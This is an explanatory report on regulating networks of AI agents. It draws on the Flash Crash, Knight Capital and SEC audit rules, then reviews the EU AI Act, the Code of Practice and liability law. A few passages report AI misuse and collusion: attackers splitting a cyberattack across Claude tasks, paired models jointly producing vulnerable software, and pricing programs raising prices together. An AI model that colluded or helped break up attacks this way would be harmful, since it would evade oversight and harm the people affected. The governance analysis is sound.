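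The firm set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time (extract in Mother Jones, 2010). The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size, which used methods that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them. There were few other buyers, so they sold to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 pm, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades added to trading volume, so Waddell & Reed's program sold faster. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for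 five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

By then many firms' programs had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving strangely. Some of the remaining offers to buy were placeholders at a cent a share, which nobody had expected to use, but automatic sell orders accepted them. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, briefly lost about 37% of its value. The SEC's chairman told Congress in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010) that 326 securities had fallen by more than 60% and that the exchanges had cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

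The stock market already had circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall. At that time of day, they would halt trading only if the Dow Jones index dropped 20%, and it never fell more than about 9%. Many of the programs followed their owners' instructions. The official report's lessons, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), include a warning that interactions between programs that execute orders and programs that run trading strategies can quickly leave a market short of buyers. Reid and colleagues warn of the same kind of failure in agent networks.

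### Missing records

Five days after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which lasted minutes, the SEC still could not name a cause. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, told Congress that investigators were examining more than 17 million trades from one hour. More than 100 SEC staff worked to reconstruct the crash, according to City A.M.'s *SEC continues to hunt for 6 May flash crash cause*. Preliminary findings appeared after 12 days and the final report on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

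The exchanges had kept a great many records, but investigators could not easily combine them. Schapiro described several problems:

- Each exchange had its own, often incomplete, system for collecting data, and formats and clocks differed between them.
- The records did not always show who had traded. To find out, the SEC had to send a series of manual requests, which could take days or weeks.
- An order could pass through several intermediaries. Staff had to study one layer of data before they knew whom to ask for the next.

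The last problem would also arise in the warehouse example, where an investigator would need X's logs to learn that Y existed, and Y's logs to find Z.

Records were better on the futures side, because the E-mini trades on one exchange and the CFTC could see account numbers and the sequence of trades. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. The official report had not mentioned him. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders. Even with these records, researchers still disagree about how much his orders mattered, and better records alone may not resolve that, because nobody can observe what the market would have done without his orders.

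### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. Its failure began inside the company, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes it in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's program divided customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, a function that had been out of use since 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.

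In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers and reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal to stop.

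Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Staff had to notice problems themselves on Knight's main risk monitor, which did not display the limits. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. While the program was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and this turned on Power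 Peg there too.

In the incentive test from the first section, *q* was effectively 1 here, because Knight bore its own trading losses whether or not anyone sued. A second technician's check would have cost almost nothing, but Knight did not require one because it had never considered in its reviews that this program might malfunction. When a company fails to take a precaution that would save it money because it has not noticed the danger, a specific rule can help in a way that larger damages cannot.

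### Limits before an order goes out

Knight was already subject to such a rule. The SEC had proposed the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in January 2010 and adopted it that November, after the Flash Crash. Traders usually reach an exchange through a broker, and some brokers had let customers' programs connect under the broker's name with no checks. The rule ended this practice by making the broker responsible for every order sent under its name.

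The broker's software must check each order before it reaches the exchange and block any that would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million and has already placed orders worth $9.8 million. If the customer's program sends another for $500,000, the broker's software must reject it, even if the customer intended the order. The checks must stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot switch them off to trade faster.

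Brokers must also review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the SEC found that he had not noticed the difference. The staff review behind it had not examined what would happen if the program that sent child orders failed. Certification gives senior executives a reason to ask questions, but it does little good if the staff who answer them have not checked for the relevant risks.

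The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), a small fraction of the trading loss. The settlement also required Knight to hire an outside consultant to review its software procedures and limits, and SEC staff could ask for reports. This requirement may have been more useful than the fine.

US regulators also changed exchange rules to pause trading in a share if its price moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced these pauses with price bands outside which the share cannot trade. They banned placeholder offers at absurd prices and set common rules for cancelling obviously mistaken trades. These measures limit the damage regardless of which program causes it.

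### European rules on testing and stopping

The European Union applied more of its rules to the trading programs themselves. Its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) took effect in January 2018. A detailed regulation under it, RTS 6, sets out what firms that use trading programs must do.

Before using a new program, a firm must test it away from the live market and confirm that it works with the exchange's systems. It must repeat the tests after any substantial change. After testing, the firm starts the program under preset limits, such as limits on the number of products it trades and the size of its orders. During trading, staff must monitor the orders in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem.

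Once a year the firm must assess its own programs, controls and staff and write a report for its senior managers to approve. It must also test whether its systems could handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Regulators can ask to see the report, but the assessment lacks the outside check that Sarbanes-Oxley requires for company accounts.

RTS 6 also requires a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. For this to work, the firm must know which program and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling alone would have done little for Knight, because so many of its orders had already become trades and the program kept sending more. Knight also needed a way to block new orders, which is why the EU regulation combines the kill function with limits that apply before an order goes out.

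The tests have a similar gap, because a firm can test whether its program works with an exchange and handles heavy traffic, but not how it interacts with competitors' secret programs. The Flash Crash involved interactions between such programs, and the exchanges' automatic trading pauses remain the main defence against another one.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

To solve its problem with records, the SEC in 2012 ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database of share and options orders. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how it works. If an investor's broker passes an order to a second broker, which splits it between two exchanges, each of the four gives the order its own identifier and reports what it did. The database links these identifiers into a chain and gives them a common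 number. A separate code for each customer lets regulators follow one person's trading across brokers.

In 2010, Schapiro described the SEC's original idea as a single tag that would stay with an order throughout its life. Under the later design, firms keep their own identifiers and the database connects them. Companies whose agents work together could do something similar without agreeing on one logging system, if each recorded the identifier it received and the one it passed on. If one company kept no records, however, it might be impossible to connect the identifiers used before and after it.

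The system took far longer to build than planned. The SEC did not approve the exchanges' plan until 2016. The exchanges missed the first reporting deadline in 2017 and later replaced the contractor. Brokers began reporting trades in 2020, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the Flash Crash.

It also cost much more to run than the SEC's 2016 estimate of about $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was initially more than $248 million, partly because trading had grown. The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. The 2026 budget is down to about $156 million, and in December 2025 the company that runs the system proposed changes to save $55 million to $73 million a year, as the law firm Katten explained. The exchanges and brokers have fought over who pays, and in 2025 a federal appeals court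 threw out the SEC's order on how to share the cost. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main lobby group, calls for the SEC to pay for the system from its own budget.

The privacy objection is that the government would hold a record of everyone's trades, even though it doesn't suspect most of these people of anything, and that hackers might steal the record. SEC Commissioner Peirce (2026) called the system "expensive, contentious, and perilous to privacy" in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*. Investors have also sued over whether the SEC had the authority to require the system.

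The SEC has given way on much of this. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in 2025 it let them stop collecting most names and addresses. In January 2026 it allowed them to delete the personal details they already held. Regulators can still follow a customer's code across the market, but they must ask the broker whose it is. This is slower than the 2012 plan but much faster than starting from separate exchange records. It is a sensible compromise for anyone designing records of what AI agents do.

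### What carries over to agent networks

The most useful idea is to make one company responsible at the point where a program can do damage. A broker does not have to understand a customer's program to block an order that is too large. In the warehouse example, Z places the order and pays, so it is in the broker's position. Z could refuse any purchase above a limit, which would have stopped the mistake even if nobody noticed the confusion over units. The retailer would have to set the limit, because Z has no other way to know that the quantity is wrong.

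A stop function would also help, but it would have to reach every agent handed the task, including those at other companies. Common identifiers would make that easier. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo that draws partly on financial markets, recommends standard agent identifiers and automatic containment.

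The Consolidated Audit Trail covers 26 exchanges, and a broker must have a licence and follow the exchanges' rules to trade on them. An agent on the open internet can contact another without going through anything like an exchange, so there may be no one with the power to exclude a company that keeps no records.

A stock order specifies the share, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell, in a fixed format that software can check in microseconds. Agents, however, often pass tasks to one another in ordinary language, and a rule against misleading instructions is harder to program than a limit on the number of shares. Records of agents' messages could also contain far more private information than a list of trades.

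Finally, trading losses are easy to count and often reversible. Knight could have put a dollar figure on its position at any moment, and after the Flash Crash the exchanges agreed the same day on which trades to cancel. If an agent leaks medical records or deletes a company's files, there is no running total to trigger a limit, and cancelling its remaining tasks will not undo the damage. The financial rules therefore fit best where agents buy things and make payments. The banks and payment companies that move the money are already licensed, and lawmakers could require them to check an agent's spending limit before they pay.

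## The European Union's safety rules for AI, 2021 to 2026

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people there use the output.

The EU's AI Act takes its method from EU laws on products such as toys and lifts. Legislators write broad safety requirements, standards bodies supply the technical detail, and in most cases the manufacturer checks its own product and puts a CE mark on it. Most products therefore go on sale without the official approval that a new aircraft or medicine needs. If a product later seems unsafe, national authorities can demand the manufacturer's records, impose a fine or order a recall.

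### Risk classes and self-assessment

The Act bans some uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an explanatory web page, lists nine, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that create fake nude images of real people. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face few or no specific duties. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as a surgical robot. It can also be high-risk because its use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include hiring, education, essential services such as credit, critical infrastructure and policing.

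Before selling a high-risk system, its developer, called the provider in the Act, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this alone. It checks its technical documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an outside organisation, called a notified body, may do the assessment instead. The Act requires a notified body mainly for biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied official standards, and for products that need one under their own safety laws.

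Self-assessment is quick, and the provider usually knows its system best, but it is not an audit because nobody outside the company signs off on the findings. The provider's main reason to be thorough is that an authority may later ask for the file and can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The late standards

The Act's requirements are general. For instance, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of robustness, but an engineer cannot test for that without knowing what "appropriate" means. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should supply the missing detail. Once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume by default that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.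 Providers may use other methods but must show that those methods are good enough.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The first standard came out that month.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches the main drafts to the Act's articles. The table adds the latest stage reported for each draft in the Parliament's note or Data Protection Report.

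| Subject of the standard | Articles of the Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Published in October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | Draft open to public comment by May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft open to public comment by May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | Still in preparation in May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Still in preparation in May 2026 |
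| Data quality and bias | 10 | Still in preparation in May 2026 |

The standards bodies had aimed to finish by the end of 2026, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful vote at the comment stage. Only one standard was out by October, so that target looks ambitious. The finished standard concerns how a company organises its work, so providers still have no official test of how well an agent should cope with a garbled message from another company's agent.

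None of the drafts treats agents as a separate category. But Nannini and colleagues report that the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous a system is, and that the cybersecurity draft flags open-ended code execution as a risk.

### When an agent network is high-risk

Whether a network is high-risk depends on what its providers intend it to do. Buying cartons falls outside the eight areas in Annex III, so the companies in the warehouse example would have very few duties under the Act. Their main duty would be to disclose that their agents are artificial, which would not have prevented the wrong order. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Nugteren) describes draft Commission guidance on disclosure from May 2026. Under that guidance, if a provider cannot tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent must identify itself as artificial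 wherever such contact is likely.

Hiring is different because selecting job applicants is an Annex III use. Suppose the retailer asks X's agent to fill a job. X's agent passes the applications to Y's agent, which summarises each CV, and Z's agent ranks the summaries. Y's agent leaves out parental leave, so some applicants' work histories show gaps. Z's agent treats the gaps as unemployment and ranks those applicants lower. The network puts many mothers at a disadvantage, even though no company designed it to.

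The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it difficult for X to argue that it never meant its agent for hiring. Under the draft, intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents taken together. If these present a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat such uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers advertise their products for recruitment or legal research.

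The Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, even in Annex III areas, and Y might argue that writing summaries is only preparation. But under the draft guidelines, several AI systems that together materially influence a decision about a person count as one system. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that this extends to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, and that having a person check the result does not change the classification. Another firm, Freshfields, describes a limited exception for genuinely separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work. An agent that only booked the interviews might qualify.

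BSA, a software industry group, objects that the draft abandons the Act's focus on actual risk, because a harmless component can lose its exemption over the system around it. The objection is reasonable in the case of a company that sells a general summarising tool and cannot see what its customers connect to it. But without some such rule, a provider could split a CV-ranking system into five agents and claim the exemption for each by calling its work preparatory.

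The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian AI institute Mila who also works at Microsoft, points out that the draft covers agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose, but not harm that arises between separately controlled agents when none of them serves such a purpose. The draft therefore does not cover harm in the warehouse chain.

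The Commission could narrow the gap by adding uses to Annex III. Nugteren discusses a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues to classify any sufficiently autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its field. She would also consider which tools an agent can use, because an agent that searches the web is very different from one with access to a bank account. Under that test, Z's payment agent might be high-risk even when it buys cartons. But a full conformity assessment seems excessive for such purchases when a spending limit would prevent most of the damage.

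### The provider's duties in the hiring network

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the result, and to repeat this throughout the system's life. Z cannot test its ranking agent with every agent that might send it summaries. But as Nugteren argues, Z will find it harder to call combinations of agents unforeseeable as they become common. She suggests testing types of interaction, such as conflicting instructions or partners with different goals. Z could also test how its agent treats a gap in a work history, even if Z doesn't know that Y exists.

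Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, contains an unusually direct requirement about interaction: a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from its contact with people or other systems. Z could sensibly comply by having its agent ask about gaps in a summary instead of guessing. A standard could turn this into a specific check, but the robustness standard is among those still unfinished.

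Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article does not require different companies' logs to be compatible. Y would have a record of the summary and Z a record of the ranking, and an investigator would have to connect them, much as SEC staff had to after the Flash Crash. If authorities treated the network as one system, its provider would presumably have to make it log the handoffs too. Engineers are developing common identifiers for agents separately from the Act.

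Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. A recruiter could reject Z's ranking, but would see no sign in the list that Y's agent had left out the parental leave. To catch the mistake, the recruiter would have to compare some of the rejected summaries with the original CVs. Nugteren adds that agents may exchange messages too quickly for anyone to review, and that future agents may not communicate in readable language.

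A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment are exempt, an approach similar to the American rule for updating medical devices. Some agents store memories and gradually adjust their behaviour as they work, and Nugteren asks for guidance on when this becomes a substantial modification.

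### Who counts as the provider

Treating the hiring network as one system leaves open which company is its provider. Under Article 25, which deals with responsibility along the supply chain, another company can take on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article.

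If X advertises its agent for all office work, X is the most likely provider. But if X has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the retailer may become the provider by using the agent for hiring anyway. Data Protection Report interprets the article this way and gives the example of a company that creates an agent to sift CVs. The retailer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it did not build, which few retailers could manage.

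Under the 2024 text of Article 25, the original provider had to give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. So the exclusion that made the retailer responsible could also deprive it of X's documents.

The same text required a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs. This suits a network whose members X chose in advance, since X could refuse to work with Y unless Y explained how its agent handles career gaps. In a network that forms at run time, X and Y may have no contract beyond any terms of service for Y's agent. Other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive, determine whether victims can recover compensation.

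### Incident reports

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority of the country where they happen. These include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

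Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidelines on these reports assume that one system causes one incident, and so leave out harm from interactions and harm that builds up over many small events. In one of their examples, pricing programs at German petrol stations reacted to one another, and prices rose without any explicit agreement. In another, attackers using Anthropic's Claude model divided a cyberattack into tasks that each looked innocent. Two of the three authors work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact.

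Better guidelines would help with only some of these cases. Setting petrol prices is not an Annex III use, so Article 73 would not normally apply however the Commission worded its guidelines. Nugteren suggests leaving such collusion to competition law. The complaint is stronger for the hiring network, where Y's agent produced a tidy summary and Z's agent ranked what it received. Each company could reasonably conclude from its own logs that it had nothing to report.

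Nugteren also notes that providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, while providers of the most capable models report to the Commission's AI Office, and each company reports only what it can see. She cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which AI systems tried to work out which agent had caused a network's failure. At best, they identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The experts had complete logs, which a single provider in a cross-company network would not have.

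Her remedy is a joint investigation, coordinated by the AI Office, with a channel for outsiders to report suspected incidents. The channel matters in the hiring example because a trade union or researcher might notice before any of the companies did that mothers were getting fewer interviews.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations. It applies to the model's provider even if other companies build the agents, and even if no agent is high-risk.

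Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give companies that build on it the information they need, and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce severe risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

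The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign, such as Meta, must show compliance another way. According to the European Parliament, the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models and points to the Code as a comparable tool. But following the Code does not give companies the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

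For models with systemic risk, signatories must write a safety framework that covers at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The framework must also state who in the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Such clear roles might have helped at Knight Capital, where nobody acted on the warning e-mails.

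Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. But the Code does not generally require an outside audit of whether the company followed its own framework.

The Code also covers groups of agents. Nugteren notes that the tendencies developers must consider in their evaluations include collusion and poor coordination with other AI systems, and that the Code's safety measures include techniques for making groups of agents safer. A developer could, for example, run copies of its model as competing shops in a simulated market and see whether they raise prices together. It could not easily repeat the test with every rival's model, and Nugteren sees this as the limit of testing one model's tendencies.

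She cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% when each worked alone. This shows that two models can each pass a test that the pair would fail. But the experiment concerned attackers who deliberately divide work between models, so it is better evidence about misuse than about accidental misunderstandings like the one over parental leave.

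### The new dates and the Commission's powers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Its preamble blames late standards and slow preparation by national governments for making compliance harder than expected. The Act now takes effect in these stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
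| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers, and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on apps that make fake nude images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices |

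Providers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 73, which requires incident reports, applies only to high-risk systems, so the postponement of the high-risk rules in practice delays those reports too.

The Commission can now demand documents from a model provider and test the model, either directly or through experts. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can impose fines up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems. Unlike damages, these fines do not require a victim to bring a claim, but the AI Office still has to discover the breach.

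The Omnibus also changed who supervises agents. The AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the model it runs on. National authorities supervise most other systems. In the hiring network, X's agent might run on X's own model and be supervised by the AI Office, while Y and Z use other companies' models and are supervised by authorities in two different countries. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

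### Do the rules fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits conventional AI much better than agents. They object that it regulates separate models and systems whose limits and risks a provider can define at release, whereas an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and other agents it later encounters. They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which model providers, system providers and deployers share responsibility but each lacks information that the others have. They consider occasional checks by regulators too weak for software that acts continuously, especially when governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise.

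In its draft guidelines, the Commission holds that the Act already covers agents, including groups of them. Much of the text supports this, including the rules on robustness and continuing risk management. Article 72 also requires providers, where relevant, to analyse their system's interaction with other AI systems after release. However, it gives them no way to combine their findings, so Y and Z could each do their analysis properly and still miss the problem with parental leave. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's help desk for the Act has described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

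The duties to share information partly address the many-hands problem. They work when one company knows it is supplying another and the two can agree on terms, but they do much less for companies whose agents began interacting a few seconds earlier. On monitoring, the Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent technical staff, but this appears in the preamble and does not itself provide the money.

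Nannini and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a high-risk agent fails the Act's current requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. On this reading, the Act would keep such agents off the market once the high-risk duties apply. The same reasoning should count against a hiring network that chooses its own members at run time, since nobody could have assessed the combination beforehand. X could still offer a hiring service if it used a fixed list of partners, tested them together and kept joint records. The retailer's warehouse agents would still be allowed to choose partners that nobody had tested together.

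## Who pays when several companies' agents cause harm, 2022 to 2026

Under the AI Act, regulators can fine a company whose system harms people, but victims have to rely on liability law for compensation. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives to adapt this law to AI. (A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law.) The revised Product Liability Directive passed in 2024, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025. The United States has no national law of either kind, so its courts mostly apply doctrines that judges developed for employees, contractors and physical goods.

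### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue for negligence, which is hard to prove when the evidence is inside another company's software. It would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and order AI providers to hand over evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

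The victim would still have had to show that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach probably influenced what the AI did, and that the AI's output led to the damage. The court would then have assumed that the breach caused the output unless the defendant proved otherwise. In the hiring network described earlier, suppose Z had failed to test how its agent treats gaps in a work history. A rejected mother would not have had to prove exactly how that omission lowered her ranking.

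On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would likely withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris, which may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects had already looked doubtful. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared that October.

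The argument resumed in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act is mainly about preventing harm, and its fines do not go to victims. A better argument against a new law is that the revised Product Liability Directive already covers many injuries to consumers.

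### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive covers software that runs in the cloud and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

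The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Developers often change their agents, so many older agents could soon fall under the new rules.

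Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The retailer in the warehouse example therefore could not claim for its unwanted cartons. The rejected job applicants could not claim either, because the directive does not cover the loss of a job opportunity. Both would have to use national law on contracts, negligence or discrimination.

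A household accident is a better fit. Suppose a woman goes abroad in November and asks X's agent to keep her heating bill down. X's agent passes the job to Y's agent, which tells Z's agent to leave the heating off until "1/12", meaning 1 December. Z's agent reads the date in American order as 12 January, so the heating is still off in late December, when the pipes freeze and burst and water ruins the house.

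A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it, including products connected to it. The householder could argue that Y's agent was defective because it sent an ambiguous date, and Z's because it acted on that date without asking.

The householder might prefer to sue X, whose name she knows. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective component connected to its product if it made, authorised or consented to the connection. She could argue that X consented in advance to every partner its agent might pick. X would reply that nobody can consent to a connection with a company they have never heard of. The text supports either reading, and courts have not yet applied it. Her argument seems stronger, because X chose to build an agent that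 finds its own partners.

If she wins on this point, she can collect her whole loss from X, because companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, meaning each is liable to the victim for the full amount. X can then try to recover money from Y and Z under national law. X's terms of service cannot limit what it owes her.

Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, so harm during development, such as a model damaging someone's property in a test, may fall outside the rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate partly to such incidents. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new law to cover testing and development.

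### Evidence held by other companies

Proving a defect in someone else's agent is hard, so the directive requires courts to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the householder has shown that her claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In especially complex cases, a victim who would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or its effect needs to show only that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

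The directive requires disclosure only from the defendant. If the householder sues X, the only evidence X has may be its original request to Y. Germany's new law also lets courts order evidence from suppliers and software providers who are not parties to the case, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes. These third parties can still withhold trade secrets, and if they refuse to cooperate, the court can penalise them but cannot presume a defect.

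Italy's separate rules for harm from AI took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a court can order system logs from the defendant or a third party, and it presumes causation if the damage derives from a breach of the AI Act. Italy has thus adopted much of what the withdrawn directive would have required across the EU. But a third party that ignores an order faces a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000, which a large company might pay to keep its logs private.

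Disclosure also depends on someone having kept a record, because German courts can make a company compile information it already has but cannot recover messages that nobody saved.

### Which countries are ready

All 27 member states must adopt the directive by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve others had draft laws. Seven more had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, so at least four states have now adopted the directive.

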